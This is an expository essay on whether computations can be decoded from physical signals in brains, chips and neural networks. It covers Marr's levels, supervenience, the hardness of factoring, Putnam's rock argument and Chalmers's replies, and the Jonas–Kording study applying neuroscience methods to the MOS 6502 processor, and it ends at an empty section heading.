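# Can high-level computational content be decoded from physical signals in brains and neural networks?

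## What it means to read a computation off a physical system

Decoding is the attempt to use measurements of a system's physical state to work out what the system computes, remembers or represents. For example, neuroscientists use brain scans to predict which picture a person is looking at, engineers probe undocumented chips to find out what the chips do, and machine-learning researchers search trained neural networks for the numbers that track things such as the subject of a sentence.

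Investigators begin with a low-level physical description of the system, such as its voltages, the electrical spikes of its nerve cells, its blood flow, or its activations, which are the lists of numbers that a neural network's layers produce while processing an input. Activations are already numbers, but investigators still have to work out what they represent, as they do with brain signals. They want to find the system's computational content, which includes its variables, its algorithm, and the information or beliefs it holds. People commonly assume that the physical facts determine the computational ones, but those who share this assumption disagree about whether an observer with limited time and data can infer one from the other.

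### Two descriptions of a cash register

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain the difference between physical and computational descriptions. A physical description of the register would list the voltage on every wire from moment to moment, and it could be complete without including a single price. A much shorter, computational description is that the machine adds up what the customer owes.

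Marr argued that one has to understand an information-processing device, such as a cash register, at three levels. The top level is what problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't matter, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions explain why the register adds rather than multiplies, because they single out addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added column by column from the right, with a carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the implementation, the hardware that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a computer built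 from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard method.

Decoding is difficult because the levels constrain each other only loosely. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and each can be implemented in many ways. Marr therefore urged "extreme caution" in inferring the brain's algorithms from recordings of nerve cells, especially before anyone has a clear idea of what the cells need to compute. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies the three levels to trained neural networks and finds a similar gap. Any network's activations can be called its representations, and the arithmetic of its layers its algorithm, but this description fits every network and leaves out what a particular one has learned.

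### Whether the mapping exists

Philosophers say that higher-level facts supervene on physical facts when the physical facts settle them, meaning that the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the physical facts also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because those supervene on the molecules, but it is not by El Greco, because that depends on the canvas's history.

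The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* turns the definition round: if sameness in the physical facts implies sameness in the higher-level facts, the first determine the second. In this form the relation is easy to write as a function. Let each possible situation x have a physical state p(x) and a computational state c(x). Supervenience is then the condition that

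if p(x) = p(y), then c(x) = c(y).

For any physical state s, we can pick a situation x in which it occurs and define h(s) = c(x). The choice of x makes no difference, since every situation with the physical state s has the same computational state. This makes h a function from physical states to computational states, with c(x) = h(p(x)) for every situation x. The function usually has no inverse, because a transistor computer and a Tinkertoy computer can be in the same computational state.

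The "cannot" in the definition can mean logically impossible or something weaker, such as impossible under the laws of nature. For example, a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity supervene on each other through a law of nature, though logic alone does not require it. A law of nature is enough for decoding. The forgery also shows that whether h exists can depend on how much the physical state includes. Whether a register's total is in cents or pence depends on the shop around it, so an h defined on the wiring alone could not return the currency.

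Even where h exists, it only pairs states with contents, like an enormous lookup table, and does not explain the pairing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes supervenience as a pattern of covariation and records a long-standing worry that the pattern may be only a sign that one set of facts determines another. The same gap appears in debates about reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone agrees that reducing one set of facts to another requires supervenience. But supervenience is not enough if reduction also requires that somebody be able to know the connection, because even a logically necessary connection may not be knowable by reasoning alone.

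### Whether anyone can compute it

Marr's discussion of numerals illustrates a small version of the problem. In binary, 1,048,576 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so it is easy to see that it is a power of 2. The decimal numeral represents the same number, but the reader has to do some arithmetic to discover this. Each notation makes some facts about a number explicit and leaves others for the reader to work out.

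Finding a number's prime factors can become impractical. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so a function from numbers to their factors exists. A simple way to compute it is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on. This is quick for 15, but a number of n digits can take around 10^(n/2) divisions, so two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, here the number of digits, n. School multiplication runs in polynomial time because it takes roughly n² steps. Trial division does not, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers.

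The RSA numbers, challenge problems for testing RSA encryption, illustrate the practical effect, since RSA's security rests on the difficulty of factoring. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. Trial division could have taken some 10^130 steps. Even with a far better method, the general number field sieve, Lu needed about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time spread over many machines, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record lasted sixteen days. The 896-bit number that replaced it was also factored through computing power, not a faster method. The recommended minimum for real keys is 2,048 bits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that breaking one would take roughly ten billion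 times the effort of RSA-260, assuming no better algorithm and no large quantum computer.

Checking a proposed factor takes only one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out, so answers to factoring problems are unusually easy to verify. Researchers decoding brains and networks rarely have such a check, so they need another source of ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer.

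A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No fast general method is known for any NP-hard problem. One example is finding a subset of a long list of whole numbers that adds up to a given target. Factoring has not been proved NP-hard, and is considered hard because no one has found a fast general method for conventional computers. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it implies that no fast method is likely to handle every instance but leaves open how hard the typical instance is. Instances of the same problem can differ widely in difficulty. Half of all whole numbers are easy to find a factor for because they are even, while the RSA numbers were constructed to be hard to factor. A proof that some decoding problem is NP-hard would therefore not show that any particular brain or network is unreadable.

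The results also usually assume that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The original conjecture remains open, and Anthropic stated in its documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

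Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explained, so whether factoring is tractable depends on the kind of machine. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a way to factor efficiently on ordinary hardware. The paper behind the rumour did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). It did lower Anthropic's confidence in two newer encryption standards but posed no practical threat to them, as The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported. While the rumour lasted, nobody could refute it by citing a proof that factoring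 is hard.

### What the observer has to work with

A neuroscientist decoding a computation has to find the function h as well as compute it, whereas someone factoring a number already knows what a prime factor is. The chances of success depend heavily on what is available.

Suppose six wires in a cash register hold the running total in binary, and an observer gets a single perfect snapshot of them: high, low, low, high, low, high. If high means 1 and the leftmost wire is the most significant bit, the total is 37. If the rightmost wire is the most significant bit instead, the total is 41. If low means 1 and the leftmost wire is the most significant bit, the total is 26. The observer can't tell from the snapshot alone which total is correct.

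Recording the wires over time helps the observer choose between readings, particularly if the inputs are recorded too. Suppose the cashier keys in an item costing one cent and the last two wires swap, giving high, low, low, high, high, low. On the first reading, the total went from 37 to 38. On the right-to-left reading, it fell from 41 to 25, which is hard to explain by a price of one cent. The third reading still fits, because the value went from 26 to 25, as it would in a machine that subtracts each price from a budget of 63. Only the outputs give evidence against it. If the display changes from 37 to 38, the observer has a reason to call the machine an adder.

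An observer may also be able to intervene, for example by forcing one wire high and watching the display. If the observer has several hundred snapshots, each labelled with the correct total, a statistical program can learn to predict the total without anyone understanding the wiring. But somebody must already know the correct totals and have thought to ask about them. Davies and Khakzar consider this a serious weakness of methods that rely on labels, since nobody can know in advance which properties a network represents, and the labels may leave out the most important one.

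Finally, a hard decoding may have a key, which is a short piece of information that makes it easy. For an RSA number, either prime factor is a key, because dividing the number by it gives the other.

### Three grades of success

Claims to have decoded something vary in strength. The weakest is readout, which means that the observer can predict a variable from the signals. A stronger claim is causal use, which means that changing the signal that carries the variable changes the system's behaviour as predicted. The strongest is algorithm recovery, which means that the observer has found the steps the system takes from input to output.

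An observer can decode a value from part of a machine even if the machine makes no use of the value there. If the register copied each total into a spare memory cell that no other part of the machine ever read, an observer recording from that cell could predict the total perfectly. But overwriting the cell would not change the display, the receipt or the next sum. Researchers face the same problem with probes, which are small programs they train to predict some property from a network's activations. Perhaps the most important concern about probes, according to Davies and Khakzar, is that a successful one shows that the property can be predicted from the activations but not whether the network uses it.

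A decoder may also supply the answer itself rather than read it from the system. A flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can memorise the right answers whatever network it is attached to. Factoring gives an extreme case. The state of a memory chip that stores the digits of RSA-260 determines that number's two prime factors, but it would be odd to say that the chip represents them, and a decoder that printed them would have done the factoring itself. For this reason many researchers prefer simple probes, though Davies and Khakzar note that a simple probe will miss whatever a network encodes in a complicated way.

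Testing for causal use requires an intervention. If the observer changes the working total from 37 to 47, and the next one-cent item brings up 48, the wires do what the observer thought. Interventions in brains and networks are rarely so clean. They may leave copies of the information elsewhere or damage other information, and either problem makes the result harder to interpret. Two different variables can also have equal effects on behaviour, so that the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

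Even a clean result doesn't show which algorithm the system uses. One register might add column by column, while another counts upwards one cent at a time. Both hold the total on the same wires and respond to tampering in the same way. An observer could tell them apart by following the intermediate steps, or by noticing that the counting machine takes longer over expensive items. Marr put much weight on this second kind of evidence, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of experiments on human perception. In neural networks, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the parts and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. Davies and Khakzar report that there, too, different analyses can yield different circuits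 for the same behaviour.

### Where people disagree

Optimists hold that physical signals contain computational content and that the obstacles to decoding it are practical ones, such as too few electrodes, low-resolution scanners and crude software. On this view, each improvement in the tools should let researchers decode more variables and eventually more algorithms.

Others accept that the physical facts determine the content but doubt that this makes it readable. They compare the problem to factoring, where a number determines its prime factors but finding them can be infeasible. They can also cite proofs that finding circuits in neural networks is computationally hard, and a thought experiment about a mind that runs entirely under encryption, with the key destroyed.

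A more radical view is that the physical facts leave the content partly undetermined, so no tool or amount of computing could recover a single right answer. Some philosophers have gone as far as claiming that a rock implements every program. In the milder case of the register, the same sequence of voltages can be described as adding to a total or as subtracting from a budget of 63. The machine's connection to a display, and to people who pay the amount shown, favours one description over the other. Someone who counts those connections among the physical facts can say that the facts determine the answer after all, but someone who wants to read the computation from the wiring alone cannot.

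## A rock described as a computer

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If the proof works, no answer to a decoding question is better than any other. An observer who said that a rock was controlling a traffic light would be no more wrong than one who said the same of the controller at the junction. Putnam was arguing against a theory he had once defended, that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs that program too, either rocks have minds or the theory is false.

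### Putnam's proof

Each program is a finite-state automaton, which has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Putnam used a machine that alternates between two states, but the method is easier to see with three. Suppose a traffic light changes once a minute, from green to amber to red and back to green. Over the seven minutes starting at noon, it is green, amber, red, green, amber, red, green.

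Now consider a rock over the same seven minutes. Putnam assumed that the rock's total physical state, down to the last detail, is never the same at two different times, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, no two of these sets overlap.

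We next group the sets by calling the rock "green" when its state belongs to s1, s4 or s7, "amber" when it belongs to s2 or s5, and "red" when it belongs to s3 or s6.

| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Label | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |

Under these labels the rock goes through the same sequence as the traffic light. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, since the laws of physics and the conditions around the rock determine how it evolves. The argument doesn't depend on using a traffic light or a rock, so it should work for any automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a physical state.

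The argument doesn't fail just because the groupings look contrived. In a memory chip, a vast number of different arrangements of electrons also count as the same stored 1. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, declined to object on these grounds because he saw no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural ones.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle concluded that observers assign computations to objects rather than discovering them there. He gave no proof, but *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022)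 describes one that the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied. Copeland's proof allows the parts of the supposed computer to occupy different parts of the wall at different times.

Shagrir points out that computer scientists work hard to find faster methods of factoring large numbers, but on Putnam's account a rock already runs both the slow methods and the fast ones.

### States and inputs that did not occur

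Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched the rock to one run of the machine, not to the machine itself. An object implements an automaton only if it would move from any given state to the correct next one. The rock fails this test even for the states it actually went through, because if a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state that has no label.

It also fails for states that never occurred. Suppose the traffic light has a fault state, in which it flashes and after which it always turns red. There was no fault between 12:00 and 12:07, so none of the rock's states is labeled "fault", and nothing about the rock corresponds to the rule that red follows a fault.

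Chalmers then showed that Putnam could repair the proof. The object needs a clock, a part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. Suppose the dial is at setting 1, and clock readings 1, 2 and 3 stand for green, amber and red. We can use the unused setting 2 for the fault state by labelling the same readings "fault", "red" and "green" at that setting, and so on. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from fault to red, as the rule requires. Many ordinary objects contain a clock and a dial, and marks on a rock can serve as the dial. Chalmers therefore accepted that such objects implement every automaton without inputs, and concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

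When a machine has inputs, its next state can depend on them as well as on its current state. If the light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, whether it changes depends on the button, but the clock in the rock runs the same way whether or not anyone presses the button. Putnam had conceded that his theorem doesn't extend to machines with inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that a physical system with inputs and outputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If so, an observer could find out what a system does but couldn't recover its algorithm, because there would be no fact about how the system does it.

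Chalmers found that this weaker claim holds for any system that has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Each possible history of button presses puts the system into a different state, and we can label that state with the one the traffic light would have reached after the same history. One strange result is that a machine that outputs 0 for every number, once given a dial and a recorder, implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

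Chalmers's solution was to describe computations by their parts. A cash register's running total, for example, has a units digit, a tens digit and so on, and the tens digit after an addition depends partly on the units digit before it, because of the carry. He required each part of the formal state to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The system must also follow the computation's rule for how the parts change, for every combination of values they could take, including combinations that never arise.

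A recorder can't easily meet this requirement. Suppose each digit of a fake register is a region that keeps its own record of the prices keyed in. If we replace the units region with a different one, the tens region will behave as before, because its record doesn't depend on the units region. In a real register, the carry might change. To fake this dependence, every region would have to record the complete previous state of every other region. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, and the fake would soon be too large to fit in the universe.

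This rules out rocks and walls as word processors, but an object can still implement more than one computation. A rock implements trivial automata, such as one with a single state that never changes, and a laptop can run several programs at once. Chalmers accepted that observers may choose which of these descriptions to use, but held that whether a description is true does not depend on them. Shagrir agrees that implementing several computations is harmless, since neuroscientists could still discover which complex automata a brain implements. The requirement of separate regions may be too strict, though. Chalmers noted that a computer with virtual memory stores the same variable in different places at different times, depending on where there is space. He also thought that the gigantic fakes should not count as implementations even if one could exist, but left open what further condition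 would exclude them.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's result against Chalmers. He argued only that every open system, over a limited period, implements the sequence of states that an automaton goes through as it executes its program, and gave up the stronger claim that every open system implements every automaton. Chalmers's reply doesn't refute this, because it concerns what a system would have done in other circumstances. Whether such unrealised possibilities can matter to a mind is a separate dispute, but they clearly matter to an observer, who can't tell from a recording of one run which of many possible machines produced it.

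### Playing chess with a rock

Another reply uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, to consider how much work it takes to translate between the rock's states and the supposed computation. Putnam chose his labels after working out what the traffic light would do. To describe a rock as playing a game of chess in the same way, someone would have to know all the moves first. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, illustrates the point with the whole numbers. We can match each step of any computation to the next whole number, but this only counts the steps, and nobody would say that the numbers had computed anything.

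Suppose somebody claims that a rock plays chess. To get moves from it, they need an encoding program that turns a chess position into instructions for preparing the rock, perhaps by heating it in certain places, and a decoding program that turns measurements of the rock a minute later into a move. To test the claim, we could ask them to fix both programs before we give them a thousand new positions. We would record how good the moves were and how much time and memory the two programs used, then repeat the test with random numbers in place of the measurements.

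If the moves are just as good the second time, the rock contributed nothing and the translation programs were playing chess by themselves. If a real chess computer's output were replaced with random voltages, the moves would be nonsense, because its encoding program only has to turn pieces and squares into voltages and its decoding program only has to turn voltages back into a move.

The conjecture is that for any chess program that consults a rock, there is another that plays equally well, using similar amounts of time and memory, without the rock. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would require a precise account of the rock's physics and of how its states are written down as data. But the conjecture is very plausible, and it gives a reason to say that the rock is not playing chess, independent of anyone's purposes or interpretation.

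Complexity theorists already guard against translations that solve the problem themselves. They often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by giving a reduction, a method of solving the second problem with the help of a solver for the first. If the method is powerful enough to solve the second problem unaided, it can ignore the solver, and the reduction doesn't show that the first problem is at least as hard. For problems solvable in polynomial time, theorists therefore use weaker reductions, such as ones whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. By the same standard, anyone who claims that a rock plays chess would need to use translation programs too weak to play chess. Strictly speaking, results about how the required resources grow with the size of a problem apply to chess on larger and larger boards, because the ordinary board has a fixed size.

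The way we write the inputs matters too. Factoring would be trivial if every number came already written as a product of primes, because the factoring would already be done. Similarly, a flexible probe can perform a computation itself rather than detect one in the system, and an elaborate translation can make a neural network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't use. But a system can be computing even when its states are hard to translate. For example, a computer can process encrypted data even though reading its computation without the key is infeasible.

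*A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation (2015)* treats Putnam's theorem as a practical challenge for people who want to compute with unusual materials. It replaces the question of whether some mapping exists with the problem of finding the automaton that a given physical system "naturally" implements.

### One gate, two functions

Some ambiguities remain even after both replies. One example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Voltages between 1 and 4 volts count as low, and those between 5 and 9 volts count as high. The output is high only when both inputs are high. We can let high stand for 1 and low for 0, or the other way round.

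| Inputs (voltage) | Output (voltage) | If high = 1 | If low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low is 1, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, and each wire is a separate part of the gate, so Chalmers's conditions don't favour either. The amount of computation needed for translation doesn't favour either one, since switching descriptions only requires swapping 0 and 1. The cash register that could be adding to a total or subtracting from a budget of 63 had the same ambiguity, because swapping every 0 and 1 in a six-bit number n gives 63 − n.

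One response is that this only changes the names, which makes no difference to how the gate works. Shagrir devised a harder case in which the names stay the same, with high always 1 and low always 0. His circuit has three voltage ranges (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 volts). The output is in the lowest range if both inputs are, in the highest range if both inputs are, and in the middle range otherwise. If we count the middle range as low, the circuit computes AND, and if we count it as high, the circuit computes OR. We can also keep the three ranges separate and say that it computes a three-valued function.

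Philosophers disagree about what could settle such cases. Gualtiero Piccinini, who thinks of computers as mechanisms with functions, looks at how the circuit connects to its immediate surroundings, such as sensors and motors. He also argues that a system normally performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the differences between its inputs and outputs. This would favour the three-valued function. But engineers sometimes use only part of what a component can do, and evolution doesn't guarantee efficient designs. Connecting the circuit to a robot arm may not help, because the arm's movements would look the same whether three of its positions mattered or only two.

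Others appeal to what the states represent. Mark Sprevak calls it "the received view" that a physical process must have representational content to be a computation. By this he means only that its states are about something. Dewhurst rejects this view in order to keep computation objective. Shagrir defends a version of it. He accepts that whether a system implements an automaton doesn't depend on what its states mean, but argues that to compute, the system must also have some states that represent things.

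A fire-safety system shows how a gate's surroundings can help determine what it computes. Suppose two smoke detectors each send a gate a high voltage when they detect smoke, and a high output from the gate opens the sprinklers. The sprinklers come on only if both detectors find smoke, so it is natural to call the gate an AND gate. Now suppose the detectors send a low voltage for smoke and a low output opens the sprinklers. Either detector can now turn them on, so the same gate works as an OR gate. Sprevak and Shagrir think the gate's computation depends on the voltages representing smoke. Other philosophers think the system's function is enough to determine the computation. By function they mean what the system's designers built it to do or, in an organism, what evolution selected it for, and they allow this to involve things well beyond the sensors and motors.

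Some philosophers instead let the answer depend on what the investigator is trying to explain. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that even if every object can be described as performing every computation, the claim that a system implements a particular one need not be trivial, because it becomes a substantive claim once the context settles how to regard the system. In the fire-safety system, for example, once we agree that a low voltage means smoke, an engineer can test whether the gate computes OR and might find that it doesn't.

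## Microchips: looking for the program in the hardware

Ordinary microchips are useful for testing decoding methods because engineers designed them and know what they compute. An investigator can study a chip as though nobody understood it, then compare the results with the documented design.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a small processor and learned little about how it works, although they could see everything that happened inside it. Security engineers, however, have identified most of the instructions in a running program from little more than a chip's power consumption.

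### A processor as an experimental animal

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at close range, and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. He meant this as a criticism of molecular biology. He thought someone who understood a radio should be able to repair a broken one.

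Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, looked for a system that was more complicated than a radio but that people still understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version of which ran the Atari games console. A project called Visual6502 had already dissolved the packaging of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and traced the wiring using software and manual labelling. The resulting netlist, a list of the chip's components and their connections, contained 3,510 transistors, not counting about a thousand simpler ones that the team inferred from the circuit.

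A simulator based on the netlist computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor over time, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. The recording has no noise or gaps, and the experimenter can alter any part of the simulated chip. No neuroscientist has anything like this for a brain. Jonas and Kording used three video games as behaviours, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and simulated ten seconds of each.

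Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* explains the reason for using such a system. Neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without suitable data, and they can't tell which data would be suitable without methods they trust. The chip provided both the data and the ground truth.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers hold one byte each, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts their contents. The unit's byte adder is made of single-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to a description like this.

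### What the standard methods found

They first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) to sort nerve cells into types by where they are and what they connect to. When they ran it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, it picked out the transistors that store a bit from one clock tick to the next, two groups that mostly act as inverters (turning high into low and low into high), and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. An engineer would recognise these groups. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect how the designers used it, and knowing them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. Researchers with complete wiring diagrams of animals have a similar problem.

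Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, the counterpart of studying patients with brain damage. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The transistors that only one game needed are not specialised for that game, although Jonas and Kording joked that they might have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Such a transistor may belong to an adder, for example, and only one of the games may happen to need that part of the adder before its first picture. A neuroscientist who found cells that an animal needed for only one behaviour might conclude from similar evidence that the cells specialised in it.

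In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. She finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards and correctly concludes that a working display requires the card, but she still doesn't know what the card does. Although lesions are interventions, they don't demonstrate causal use, because they don't reveal which variable a part carries.

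Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate depends on a variable such as the angle of a line the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning, much like cells in the visual system. The paper shows five of them, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Their rates probably varied with the stage of the game, which also affected what was on the screen. An observer could use these transistors to help predict brightness but would be wrong to conclude that they directly control it.

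The next analysis measured how often transistors switch together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switch at once. Recordings of nerve cells show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across the group, and some researchers take it as a clue to how the cells interact. The chip produces this pattern through very simple interactions, so the pattern is not evidence of anything sophisticated.

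Many brain recordings measure the average activity of a region rather than single cells. To imitate them, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within patches of the chip. The results looked rather like real brain signals. Different patches had different rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportion that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system is organising itself close to a tipping point. An engineer knows that these rhythms are by-products of running the program and are little guide to how information moves through the chip.

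They then applied a method called Granger causality to these averages to look for influences between regions. To test whether region X influences region Y, an investigator predicts Y's activity from Y's own past, then again from the past of both regions. If the second prediction is better, X is said to Granger-cause Y. They could tell which findings to trust only because they knew the chip's design. The method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But in *Donkey Kong* it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

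Finally, they used a method that approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as weighted sums of a few underlying signals. They tried different numbers of signals and chose six, which gave the clearest results. Two of the six closely matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the line that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. The readout succeeded, but they could recognise these signals only because they had 25 known signals from inside the chip to compare them with. Knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory also falls far short of explaining how it computes.

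Jonas and Kording concluded that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. This was a judgement, since they had no numerical measure of understanding, but it is hard to dispute because none of the methods revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the experiment was too narrow. Jonas and Kording recorded only the games starting up, with nobody playing them. The simulator ran at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousand times slower than the real chip, and nobody had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware. The processor may never have used many of its abilities. Jonas and Kording accepted this, and added that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating one arithmetic operation. They didn't write such test programs because neuroscientists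 can't load custom code into an animal. This makes the comparison with neuroscience fairer, but the study therefore doesn't show how much the same methods could reveal to someone who controlled what the chip was running.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objected that the study left out stimulation, in which experimenters activate small groups of cells and observe the effects. On a chip, they could vary the voltages on a single transistor until they understood it, then study a few transistors together to discover the logic gates, and then study an adder. If they also had the wiring diagram, they might arrive at the engineer's description. Benster acknowledged that this would be harder in a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether they form a hierarchy. He also suggested that lesions may be more informative in brains, because a damaged computer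 tends either to work or to crash, whereas zebrafish larvae with small lesions kept swimming in slightly different ways.

Another objection is that a chip isn't a brain. Nerve cells are slower and noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and their arrangement evolved instead of being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be cautious about generalising from one to the other, but replied that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor. The objection may be awkward for those who run the largest brain-mapping projects to make, because these projects assume that the brain works like a supercomputer, according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017).

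In *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, Coward (2024) accepted the result although he held that brains are nothing like computers. In his view, engineers understand computers because they can translate between descriptions at many levels of detail. Every level uses the same two kinds of process, carrying out instructions and reading or writing data. Coward thinks neuroscientists need a similar set of linked descriptions, built from different kinds of process.

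Others have defended the comparison as good scientific practice. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) notes that AI researchers always test new methods on standard datasets or on artificial data with known properties. Testing a method on a system with a known answer follows the same principle, and researchers have since built small neural networks for such tests.

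Neuroscientists sometimes treat strong tuning or a distinctive rhythm as evidence of what a part of the brain does. The same evidence was misleading in the chip, so it can't be enough by itself. This is the most important conclusion, and it holds even if chips don't resemble brains. Some of the methods may still work better on brains, but their users would need separate evidence for that.

### A better method on the same chip

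Kording later returned to the 6502 in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). To find which transistors influence which, Wang and Kording altered them one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to predict these influences from recordings of the chip running undisturbed, using half of the transistors during *Donkey Kong*, and tested it on the other half at different times.

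The main measure of success is how well a method ranks true influences above pairs with no influence, with a maximum score of 1. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were true influences, so random guessing would score around 0.01. The trained network averaged 0.48 on *Donkey Kong*, while Granger causality and simple correlation each averaged 0.13. Without further training, the network scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*, so it had learned something about the chip rather than about one game.

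A method that scores 0.48 still makes many mistakes, and even a perfect one would only give a map of which transistors influence which. Someone would still have to work out what the transistors were computing together. A wiring diagram alone can also be hard to interpret. In the experiments, altering one transistor changed many others at one moment and hardly any at another, although the wires between them were the same.

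### Recognising instructions from power consumption

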